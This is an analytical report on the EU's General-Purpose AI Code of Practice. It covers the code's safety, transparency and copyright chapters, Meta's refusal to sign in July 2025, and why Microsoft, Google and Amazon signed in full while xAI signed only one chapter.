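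Norwell releases Alder on 1 September and gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the same day. The report explains why Norwell considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions it no longer would. It contains all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports from the outside groups. Norwell must also describe its safeguards and their limitations, and how it intends to develop Alder over the next six months. It can redact only what national security law requires.

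If the report is not ready, Norwell may deliver it up to 15 business days late, by 22 September, but only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. Norwell must also send, without delay, a shorter interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead.

Norwell does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing Alder. Officials may receive the full justification the day customers get access to the model, or three weeks later. They have seen the framework and can ask questions earlier, but most of the checking will happen once Alder is in use.

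On 4 October Norwell learns that criminals used Alder in a serious cyberattack on a bank. Norwell must submit its first report by 9 October. If the attack undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, it must also update the Model Report. Even without an incident, Norwell would have to send the AI Office an update by about 1 March 2028 if Alder was still among its most capable models and had changed in the meantime.

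The public learns much less. Norwell must publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would help people defeat the safeguards. The code does not require Norwell to publish its incident reports. Officials who receive the full documents must keep business secrets confidential, so readers of the summary cannot check what Norwell left out.

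### The Transparency chapter

The Transparency chapter is short and mostly about documentation. Its main tool is the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which covers topics including the model's architecture, training, data sources and energy consumption. Companies may use another format if it contains the same information. They must keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

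Most people will never see a completed form. Companies that build products on the model receive the parts intended for them and can ask for additional information, which the provider should normally supply within 14 days. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office receives its parts only on request, and it must state the legal basis for the request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. In the example above, Norwell would have to complete the form by 1 September but might never have to send it to the AI Office.

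### The Copyright chapter

The five copyright measures cover a single duty in the AI Act, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A signatory must put its policy in a single document and make someone responsible for carrying it out. The drafters encouraged companies to publish a summary but did not require it.

The European Commission's text states that following the copyright chapter does not amount to complying with copyright law. A publisher can still sue a signatory that has followed every measure, and may win. The chapter helps a company only in its dealings with the AI Office.

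EU copyright law lets a company copy works for text and data mining without permission if it has lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out. Most of the code's rules on collecting data apply these two conditions to web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically.

To ensure lawful access, signatories must not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also keep their crawlers away from websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. An EU website is to link to the official lists of these sites.

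Rights holders consider the rule on piracy too narrow. *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, by the Swedish anti-piracy group Rättighetsalliansen, objected that companies could scrape any pirate site that no court or authority had yet recognised as one. Court cases are slow and there are many such sites, so the gap could be large. The drafters kept the limit in the final code. The limit is practical because a crawler can follow a list of recognised pirate sites but cannot judge whether a site is legal. Copying from a site that is not on the list can still be unlawful.

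Signatories must obey opt-outs made through robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. This works well for a newspaper with its own website but less well for a novelist or photographer whose work appears on other people's sites. Signatories must therefore also respect other machine-readable opt-outs, such as information embedded in an image file, but only if a standards body has adopted the method or it is widely used and generally agreed in talks at EU level. Until then, robots.txt is the only method the code names.

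These rules cover crawling by the company or on its behalf, but not ready-made datasets that others compiled. Copyright law still applies to such datasets, but rights holders would have to enforce it themselves.

Google and Microsoft also run search engines, so a publisher might fear that blocking their AI crawlers would make its pages harder to find. The code encourages companies with search engines to prevent that effect but does not require them to.

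The code also covers what the model produces. Signatories must use "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to stop a model from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way, and their terms of use must forbid infringing uses. For open-source models, a warning in the documentation can replace the ban. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, pointed out that the final text no longer has a measure against "memorisation", in which a model retains passages from its training data. A company can therefore meet this commitment with a filter that blocks the passages before they reach the user, even if they remain in the model, although such a filter does little if others run the model on their own machines.

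Finally, signatories must name a contact for rights holders and accept complaints that they have broken the chapter's commitments. They must deal with complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time", but the code sets no fixed deadline. They may ignore complaints that are clearly unfounded or that repeat one they have already answered.

### What the companies had already promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the four companies and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and all four had done so by mid-2025. They had therefore already accepted in principle the basic procedure in the code's safety chapter of testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds and adding safeguards.

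Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) shows how close a company's own safety policy could be to the code. Microsoft tracked three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. It rated each as a low, medium, high or critical risk, and it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not sufficiently reduce a risk. Senior executives made the final decision on release, and Microsoft repeated its assessments at least every six months.

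Microsoft's approach had gaps, however. The company did not track harmful manipulation. It automatically tested models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the AI Act, although it also tested smaller models that it expected to be highly capable. It involved outside experts "as appropriate", whereas the code requires a company to have a specific reason for leaving them out.

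*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of all four companies. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored 21%, Google 20%, and Microsoft and Amazon 18% each. The highest score was Anthropic's 34%. The researchers deliberately set a high standard and assessed only the documents, not how safely the companies behave. By these scores, Meta had promised about as much on paper as the three companies that signed.

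The promises differed in detail. Meta described the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent more clearly than any other company and promised to stop development if its safeguards failed. But this applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm, so Meta could continue if people could already do the same damage by other means. Amazon described its security measures over nearly three pages, in more detail than any competitor. Google left itself more discretion, with phrases such as "if deemed necessary". It was the only one of the 12 companies to cover harmful manipulation along with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research by AI. It added manipulation in a version published in September 2025, after the code came out.

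The biggest change was that someone outside the company would see the evidence. Under its own framework, Amazon reported dangerous test results to its senior leadership, including the chief security officer and lawyers. Microsoft promised to publish information on a model's capabilities and risk rating, but chose what to include. Google DeepMind (2025) came closest to reporting to an authority. It said it would "aim" to share information with governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but only where sharing would help the development of safe AI. Google would have decided whether there was a danger and whether to tell anyone. None of the four had promised to give a regulator an unredacted report on every new frontier model, including those it considered safe.

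The rules on outside evaluators also went further than anything the companies had offered. According to Stelling and colleagues, none of the 12 had committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. A signatory can still do this, but it has to explain the change in the changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

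How much this reporting achieves depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to read the reports critically. The chairs of the safety chapter doubted that it did. On the day the code came out, they called for the office to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and raise pay, so that it could compete for specialists with the companies it would soon supervise.

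## Meta's refusal in July 2025 and its reasons

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the code, Joel Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign it. In the post, which ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* quoted at length, he wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He claimed that the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He argued that this overreach would "throttle" the most advanced AI in Europe and hurt European companies hoping to build on it.

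Kaplan's post was a single paragraph that named no measure in the code and no article of the Act, and Meta is not known to have given a fuller public explanation. He also did not say why Meta had rejected the whole code. The Commission had already clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) pointed out.

### Legal uncertainty

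There was real uncertainty about the code on the day Kaplan wrote. A week earlier, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) had warned that the code was no safe harbour and that the Commission had not yet published its guidelines or the template for training-data summaries. William Fry (2025), another law firm, said the missing guidelines left "some practical gaps". According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, the guidelines came out on the same day as Meta's refusal. The member states and the AI Office had not yet assessed the code.

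Most of this was settled within two weeks. By 1 August the Commission had published the template, and both the Commission and the AI Board had found the code adequate. Companies could sign at any time, so Meta could have waited for these decisions.

Other uncertainties are in the code itself and will last longer. The safety chapter often asks for measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art". The glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. A signatory's obligations can therefore change as researchers and competitors improve their methods. Signatories also agree to interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance, some of which does not exist yet.

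According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the code leaves questions open, including the criteria for reporting serious incidents. For instance, a signatory has 15 days to report "serious harm" to property, but the drafters did not specify how much damage counts as serious.

The drafters removed one source of doubt, the third draft's measure against "memorisation". According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chair told participants the drafters were reconsidering it because memorisation is a technical term without a legal definition.

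Kaplan was right that the code is vague in places, but this is a weak reason for refusing to sign. Much of the vagueness comes from the Act, which requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet that standard, but without a text that the regulator has already accepted. Digital Watch reported William Fry's analysis under a headline saying that the code created legal uncertainty for non-signatories.

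A signatory's exposure is also limited because it can withdraw at any time and does not accept future changes in advance. The European Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated version. The main uncertainty that only signatories face is that they might publicly promise more than the Act requires, a risk Paul, Weiss had identified.

### Measures beyond the AI Act

The legal scholar Martin Ebers had made a much more detailed case for this claim three months earlier, writing about the third draft in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025). He objected that a code may clarify the duties in the Act but not add to them. He did not argue that the draft's requirements were unreasonable.

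His best example was outside evaluation. The third draft would have required companies to obtain an external assessment of a model's systemic risks before release, but Recital 114 allows companies to test models internally. The final code is narrower: outsiders test the model, but the company assesses the overall risk itself, and there are exceptions.

Kaplan had a point about outside evaluation, because even in this form the measure largely removes a choice that the Act gives to companies. Lawmakers could have required outside testing but instead wrote a recital that permits either internal or outside testing, so it would be a stretch for the drafters to reply that outside testing is part of the state of the art. The code also requires companies to give outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, which the Act does not explicitly require.

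Ebers also objected to a measure on datasets that companies obtain from others. It would have required companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt. The drafters deleted this measure from the final code, so by July Meta could no longer cite it as a reason to refuse. According to COMMUNIA, the chair had told the last plenary meeting that all categories of stakeholders were criticising the measure.

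The rules on a model's output are harder to judge. Ebers argued that neither the Act nor EU copyright law makes a model's developer responsible for infringements by companies that build on the model. But the Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law and "in particular" with opt-outs, which suggests that the policy should cover other matters too. One obvious example is a model reproducing a chapter of a novel.

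The final measure is stricter in one respect than the draft Ebers criticised. The draft would have required reasonable steps to reduce the risk that products built on a model would repeatedly infringe copyright. The final code requires signatories to have safeguards "to prevent" infringing reproduction, even if another company runs the model, although the safeguards need only be "appropriate and proportionate". Lawyers writing on Mondaq described this as a move from managing risk to taking action. Only the Court of Justice could settle whether the Act supports the final measure.

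The drafters also strengthened the rule on opt-outs. They had long required only "best efforts" to comply with methods other than robots.txt, but the final version requires signatories to comply with any method that meets the code's conditions. COMMUNIA and rights holders had campaigned for this change. It has a firm basis in Article 53 of the Act, which requires companies to identify and respect opt-outs, including with state-of-the-art technology.

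Latham & Watkins noted that the code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures might conflict with how a company already divides responsibility. The guidelines are detailed, but they stay close to the Act. Article 55 does not mention board committees or internal auditors, but Recital 114 gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how to manage systemic risk, and the code lets companies organise themselves differently from the model it recommends.

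Most of the rest of the safety chapter has a clear legal basis in Article 55. Article 56, as EPRS explained, requires the AI Office and the AI Board to ensure that the code covers "at least" the obligations in the Act. The drafters made general duties specific, for example by interpreting "without undue delay" as two to 15 days, depending on the incident. The Act's wording implies some deadline, though a company might prefer a longer one than the code sets.

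The European Commission answers the charge of overreach by saying that the code "does not impose obligations" and does not exceed the scope of the Act. This is formally correct, because a company that has not signed has no obligations under the code, but it is less convincing as an answer to the concern that the code would affect non-signatories in practice. Ebers had predicted that the code would influence how the Commission interpreted the Act for everyone, and the Commission later suggested that non-signatories compare their measures with those in the code.

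Ebers went further and argued that the Commission could not constitutionally approve the third draft unchanged. He assumed that it would do so through an implementing act, which cannot amend or supplement a law. But the Commission says that it and the AI Board only confirmed the final code as an adequate voluntary tool, which weakens his argument.

### The effect on European AI

Kaplan supported his claim that the code would hold back European AI by citing the letter in which European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. The letter is evidence that European businesses were worried about the law, but it gives little support to his claim about the code, which is voluntary and cannot slow down a company that does not sign it.

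Kaplan did not estimate the damage or explain which measures would cause it. Some companies that signed had similar worries. Mistral had also asked for a delay, and Google wrote that the Act and the code risked slowing European AI.

Meta was making this argument before drafting of the code began. ITPro recalled a joint statement from the summer of 2024 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Daniel Ek of Spotify criticised Europe's "risk-averse, complex regulation". Meta therefore objected to European regulation more broadly, not only to the code's final text.

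Since the refusal, some of the code's main requirements, including safety frameworks and incident reports, have also become law in the United States. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compared the code with laws that California and New York passed in late 2025. Both states require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In California, where Meta has its headquarters, developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code is more demanding in other ways.

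### Open-weight models

Meta's open-weight models are a plausible reason for its refusal, though Kaplan did not mention them. Parts of the safety chapter are hard to comply with if a developer cannot monitor, update or take back downloaded copies of its models.

The most awkward commitment for Meta is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are no longer acceptable. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off. Meta could close its download page and change the licence for new users, but copies already downloaded would still work.

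The code's standard for safeguards is also harder for open-weight developers to meet. If a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, and nobody knows how to make them survive retraining, the developer may have to keep the model's parameters private. The code lists initially withholding the parameters as an example of a safeguard.

The Code's rules on monitoring make more allowance for open-weight developers. A signatory must monitor its model within its own products, which for Meta would include its chatbot. Elsewhere it can choose methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, or searching public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse. It does not have to record what other people do with the model on their own computers. After a serious incident, the company reports what it knows and notes what information is missing.

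Publishing the parameters can also satisfy part of the commitment to give outside evaluators free access. If the company had not published the version with the fewest safeguards, it would still need to arrange access to it.

The open-weight objection is therefore strong for a model that could help people cause a catastrophe if they removed its safeguards. It is much weaker for a model that would be reasonably safe without them, because the developer would rarely need to recall it. The code does not solve the problem of recall, so an open-weight developer has to be confident in its risk assessment before it publishes the parameters.

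But the same problem exists under the Act, which requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate the risks from its use. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models. AiNews estimated that training Llama 4 took 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold for presuming systemic risk. By refusing to sign, Meta remained free to propose a different solution, but it would have to convince the AI Office that the solution was adequate. Mistral, which also publishes the parameters of many of its models, signed the code.

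### Copyright lawsuits

Authors were already suing Meta over the books it had used to train Llama. The lawsuits gave Meta a reason to be careful about signing copyright commitments, although Kaplan did not mention this either.

The recitals to the copyright chapter contain a passage that could be particularly unwelcome. In the European Commission's text, signatories "hereby acknowledge" several points of EU copyright law. One is that the law gives rights holders exclusive rights and is "based on prior consent" unless an exception applies. Another is that text and data mining requires lawful access and no opt-out. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, remarks on the passage's unusual wording. If a signatory argued in court that it had not needed permission, the other side could quote this passage.

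Other commitments could produce evidence against a signatory. Signatories must accept complaints from rights holders, which would leave a record of what the company was told and when. A rights holder might also argue that a company that used filters to block copied passages knew its model could reproduce them.

These risks seem modest. The recital mostly restates directives that courts in the EU would apply anyway, and the drafters wrote that the chapter "in no way affects" how courts interpret and enforce copyright law. An acknowledgement of EU law would carry little weight in an American lawsuit about fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The commitments on web crawling contain no admission about data a company has already collected.

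However, signing does not help a company in court. Signatories must check that their copyright policy complies with each member state's law before they copy works there, and the chapter warns that they may be liable if they do not. A company facing lawsuits could reasonably decide that the easier dealings with the AI Office that come with signing are not worth the small additional legal risk, but there is no evidence that Meta refused for this reason.

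Meta could have signed some of the code's three chapters without signing the others. Concern about lawsuits would explain only why it rejected the copyright chapter, and concern about open-weight models would explain only why it rejected the safety chapter. Neither explains why it rejected the transparency chapter, which mostly requires documentation that the AI Office sees only on request.

### The Commission's reply and Meta's remaining duties

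Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the code "a voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark", without answering Kaplan point by point. He added that companies choosing to comply by other means "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny by the AI Office", according to AiNews. The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* attributed the same warning to a spokesperson who had spoken to Politico.

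Regnier supported part of Meta's complaint by calling the code a benchmark. If officials use the code to judge every company's measures, it also affects companies that have refused to sign. But the AI Office needs some standard for deciding which measures are adequate, and it would be strange to ignore one it had just approved.

The warning had little immediate force, since the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. For the year before that, the Commission offered to work closely "in particular" with signatories so they could keep releasing models without delays. Meta could still talk to the AI Office but had no comparable assurance.

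The AI Act requires Meta to publish a summary of its training content and adopt a copyright policy whether or not it signs the code. Some press coverage made the refusal look more significant than it was. Reuters (2025), for example, reported both as requirements for signatories. Crowell & Moring noted that the code does not cover the training-data summary.

From 2 August 2025, Meta had the same legal duties as any signatory for each new general-purpose model it placed on the EU market, including the additional duties for models that posed systemic risk.

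Meta avoided the code's more specific commitments, including those to look for outside evaluators, send the AI Office an unredacted report by the time it released a model, and set up a complaints procedure for rights holders.

### Promises Meta had already made

Meta had already made some safety commitments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risks and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. It published its own safety framework in February 2025, the same month that Kaplan attacked the draft code in Brussels.

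Meta could largely define these promises itself. It chose the thresholds, decided whether a model had reached them, and could revise its framework without outside approval. Governments had witnessed the Seoul commitments, but no regulator could demand Meta's test results or fine it for breaking the commitments.

Meta had already turned down another voluntary EU scheme, the AI Pact, a set of pledges to start preparing for the AI Act before its rules applied. When the Commission presented the first signatories in September 2024, about 100 companies had joined, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Meta, Apple and X had not, and the Observatory described them as sceptical about the EU's new AI laws.

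The Pact's pledges were much less detailed than the code and did not require outside evaluators or an acknowledgement of copyright law, so Meta's objections to those measures cannot explain why it did not join the Pact. Regnier also spoke for the Commission on that occasion and was more relaxed about companies that declined, saying they were private companies and "entitled to make their own decisions".

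## Why Microsoft, Google and Amazon signed, and on what terms

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all signed the whole code. On the day Meta refused, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign. Google announced its signature on 30 July 2025, and Microsoft confirmed its own a day later. Amazon made no announcement, but its name was on the list of signatories that the Commission published on 1 August.

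The companies had little time to decide. On 17 July the AI Office invited providers to sign and promised signatories "greater predictability" (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). The first public list was due two weeks later, the day before the legal duties began. The Commission asked companies with a model already on the market to sign before 1 August, although Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reported that they "needed to sign" by then. A company that wanted to be on the first list had to commit before it knew for certain that the code would count as proof of compliance. The Commission confirmed this only on 1 August, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

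To sign the code, a senior executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. By signing, the company signals that it intends to follow the code.

The code the companies signed is likely to change, because the AI Office will review it at least every two years. Wayne Cleghorn, a lawyer who took part in one of the working groups, told TechInformed that the text was "a best effort starting point" that would need to evolve.

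Other leading developers had fewer reservations. *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (Foo, 2025) reported that Mistral and OpenAI had already signed by 18 July. Anthropic said the code advanced "transparency, safety and accountability" (AI Magazine, 2025).

### Microsoft

Smith told Reuters he held this view because Microsoft wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. He added that the company still had to read the documents.

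The second reason fits Microsoft's behaviour during the drafting, when it sent German officials detailed comments and replacement wording. Signing gave it a formal way to continue those discussions. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI joined the Signatory Taskforce when the AI Office set it up in early 2026. Taskforce members can influence how officials interpret vague words such as "appropriate".

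Nanna-Louise Linde, Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs, explained the decision more fully in a LinkedIn post on 31 July. CIO Dive (2025) quoted her as writing that Microsoft was signing to "further build trust in Microsoft AI models", support the European AI ecosystem and demonstrate its "long-standing compliance with EU law". She also called the AI Act a complex regulation that "would benefit from simplification".

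Trust matters commercially to Microsoft, which sells software and cloud services to European companies and governments. Many of these customers have their own duties under the AI Act and depend on their suppliers for information. Six months earlier, Kakar (2025) had written in *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act* that Microsoft wanted to help customers both innovate with AI and comply with the Act, presenting compliance as part of what the company offers. The claim about long-standing compliance is weaker, because the duties for model makers had not yet begun and Microsoft had no record of complying with them.

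Linde criticized only the Act, not the code, although the drafters had not given Microsoft what it asked for in April on outside evaluation and harmful manipulation. The EU simplified parts of the Act a year later through the Digital Omnibus.

Signing required relatively little of Microsoft at first, because the company mainly resold or built on other developers' models. It offered OpenAI's GPT models through its Azure cloud and used them in its Copilot assistants. OpenAI is the provider of those models under the Act, so it has to document, test and report on them. The code does not cover Microsoft's other duties for the products it builds with them. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself if the modification takes enough computation. TechInformed reported that Commission officials expected this to happen "rarely, if at all".

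Microsoft's own models in 2025 were mostly the Phi family, small language models that anyone can download. Phi-4 has about 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft trained it on roughly 10 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, that comes to

6 × (14 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

Phi-4's training computation is therefore well above the rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model, but only about a twelfth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Microsoft published the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, so it probably qualifies for the open-source exemption from several of the basic duties.

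The Safety and Security chapter would not apply to Phi-4 unless Microsoft chose to apply it. The Commission lets companies sign the chapter even if they have no plans for a systemic-risk model, and expects them to specify which of their models they will apply it to.

Microsoft did plan to build larger models. In late August 2025, four weeks after signing, it began public tests of MAI-1-preview, a language model it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At half their peak speed, that many chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 16 days. With that much hardware, Microsoft had to expect that one of its models would soon pass that threshold, whether or not MAI-1-preview had.

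### Google

Google's decision had larger consequences because it developed its main AI product itself. The law firm Stephenson Harwood (2025) named Gemini, Google's family of large language models, as an example of what the code covers. Google offered Gemini to Europeans through its chatbot and its cloud service, and built it into products such as Search. Google does not publish how much computation it uses to train Gemini, but the models compete with the most capable in the world, which the safety chapter addresses.

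Google also released Gemma, a family of smaller models whose parameters anyone can download. The largest version of Gemma 3, released in March 2025, has 27 billion parameters, and Google trained it on about 14 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold for systemic risk.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced in a short blog post that the company would sign the code. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) noted that Google would not opt out of any measure. Walker, who in February had called the draft a step in the wrong direction, wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began".

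Walker wrote that Google was signing in the hope that the code, "as applied", would give Europeans access to good AI tools as soon as they became available. He did not mention legal certainty or lighter supervision, the main benefits the Commission was offering. He also wrote that AI could add 8%, or 1.4 trillion euros, a year to the European economy by 2034, but that figure is an estimate of the benefits of AI in general, not of what the code might cost.

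The words "as applied" suggest that Google's support depended on how the AI Office would use the code. Walker promised to work with the office to keep the code "proportionate". He said that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe. These objections are hard to test because he was writing about the Act and the code together and did not tie any of them to a particular measure, but each can be compared with the final text.

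Walker's copyright objection has some merit but is overstated. The code's rule on opt-outs is consistent with EU law. The 2019 copyright directive lets rights holders reserve their works online by "machine-readable means", without limiting them to robots.txt. The code attaches conditions to methods other than robots.txt, so it may be more lenient than the directive.

Other measures in the code commit signatories to building technical safeguards against infringing output and running a complaints procedure for rights holders, neither of which the directive requires. These measures are unlikely to overburden Google, which already handles huge numbers of copyright complaints for Search and YouTube.

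The more serious problem is that the copyright rules might reach beyond the EU, as Google complained in February. Copyright is normally territorial, so American law governs copying that takes place in the United States. But the copyright chapter covers every model a signatory places on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. The chapter follows the AI Act itself, since under Recital 106 providers should comply with the copyright duty regardless of where the training took place. Google therefore could not have avoided the problem by refusing to sign. Recitals are not binding in themselves, however, and Google could one day ask a court to read the duty more narrowly.

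The objection about **slow approvals** is the weakest of the three against the code, because signatories do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Walker may have been thinking of other parts of the Act. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, for example, must complete an assessment before selling them, in some cases with an outside body.

The code can still slow a release, because outside evaluation and any repeated tests take time. Google updates its models often, which could multiply the work, but the exception for "similarly safe or safer" models should cover many updates. The delay would be longest for a model much more capable than its predecessors, which is also when waiting is most justified.

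Google had a better case on trade secrets. Under the Act, the AI Office has to ask for technical documentation, whereas the code requires signatories to send their Model Reports unprompted. Such a report would be useful to a competitor or to someone trying to get around the safeguards.

Officials must keep Google's secrets confidential, so the secrets would become public only if someone leaked them. Refusing to sign would not have let Google withhold them, because the AI Office would probably have sent it more requests for information.

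Google therefore agreed to some extra disclosure and some copyright procedures that the law does not spell out. In return, it got an accepted way to meet duties that would have applied to Gemini anyway. Walker did not describe the bargain this way, but it explains better than his stated hopes why Google signed every chapter despite so many reservations.

### Amazon

Amazon appears never to have publicly explained why it signed. On 30 July, CIO Dive described Google as the first American cloud giant to sign publicly. A day later, MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google as the other companies that had confirmed their commitment, but did not mention Amazon. Amazon then appeared on the Commission's list of 1 August, so it must have signed between the code's publication on 10 July and that date. The exact day is not public.

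Amazon did not hide its decision. The Commission lists only signatories that agree to it, so Amazon must have consented.

*Building trust in AI* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), three weeks before the code was final, is the closest thing to an explanation of why Amazon signed. It describes how the company was preparing for the AI Act. The company had signed the AI Pact, the earlier set of voluntary pledges that Meta had declined, and had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It also promised to help customers meet their own obligations. Microsoft showed a similar concern with trust, and the two companies compete for many of the same European customers. Amazon too may have signed to reassure those customers, but it has not confirmed this.

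Like Microsoft, Amazon sells access to other companies' models. Its Bedrock service offers models from developers including Anthropic, Mistral and Meta, and those developers remain responsible for them under the Act. Amazon also has its own models, called Nova. In February 2025 Amazon (2025) announced that customers could run three of them, Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, in data centres in Stockholm, Frankfurt, Ireland and Paris. As the provider of Nova, Amazon has the same basic duties as Google has for Gemini.

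It is less clear whether any of Amazon's models belonged in the systemic-risk tier when it signed. Amazon has not published their size or how much computation it used to train them. The most capable, Nova Premier, was not among the three in the February announcement. Amazon evaluated Nova Premier for critical risks under its own safety framework, which suggests that it considered the model close to the frontier. Amazon also reported to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that it works with specialised firms and academics to test its frontier models for risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The code's requirement for outside evaluators was therefore not entirely new to Amazon, although its terms are stricter.

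Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had less to fear from signing in the short term because their existing models had a later deadline of August 2027. Phi-4, Gemma 3, the Nova models and the versions of Gemini then on sale had all reached the market before 2 August 2025. Signing mattered mainly for models the companies had yet to release.

### xAI's partial signature

Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the Grok models, took a position between Google's and Meta's by announcing on 31 July that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. According to Stieffatre, in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, xAI announced this in a post on X, the social network it owns.

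The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quoted xAI's statement at greater length. xAI acknowledged that the Act and the code had "a portion that promotes AI safety" but called the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

xAI had accepted by far the longest and most demanding chapter. This is less strange than it looks, because a copyright policy is much easier to write without help than a system for managing systemic risks. Musk had also warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, so rejecting the safety chapter would have been awkward for him.

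xAI's criticism of the transparency chapter is harder to understand. xAI did not name a transparency requirement that would harm innovation, and the Act requires nearly all the same information from it anyway, so by opting out it mainly lost a ready-made format for providing that information.

xAI objected to the copyright rules and signed only one other chapter of the code, so it avoided some real commitments, including the complaints procedure and the safeguards against infringing output. Google had complained about the copyright chapter too, but signed the whole code. Meta also objected to the copyright rules and signed nothing.

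### The reaction in Washington

Bertuzzi reported on 1 August that the Trump administration had criticised the signatures and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation is hard to sustain if taken literally, because Meta had refused outright two weeks earlier and xAI had rejected two chapters, and both could still offer their models in the EU.

A milder version of the accusation is more convincing. A regulator that offers easier treatment to companies that follow its preferred method puts some pressure on them to do so, even though the choice is voluntary.

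But most of that pressure came from the law behind the code. Without a code, Google and Microsoft would have had the same duties and less guidance on how to meet them. Neither company complained of coercion in its statement, and Walker pointed out that other American developers were signing too. They signed even though the US government was openly hostile to the code, which would have given them political cover for refusing.

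### Who is on the list

The European Commission's first list of signatories had 26 companies, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. A copy from 4 August 2025 includes the largest American developers, European model makers such as Mistral, Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Pleias, and little-known names such as Lawise, Cyber Institute and Virtuo Turing. Any provider or "potential future provider" of a general-purpose model could sign, so a company did not need to have a model on the market.

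The list grew slightly at first, as Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image-generating models, and the French software company LINAGORA joined. A later version from the European Commission has 28 full signatories. On 3 February 2026 the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29, which matches these 28 plus xAI.

Then the number fell. By 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, the list of the European Commission had 21 full signatories, and a copy from September 2026 has the same 21. Eight names had disappeared:

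- Accexible
- AI Alignment Solutions
- Cyber Institute
- Euc Inovação Portugal
- Humane Technology
- Lawise
- re-inventa
- Virtuo Turing

One new name, AI Studio Delta, had appeared.

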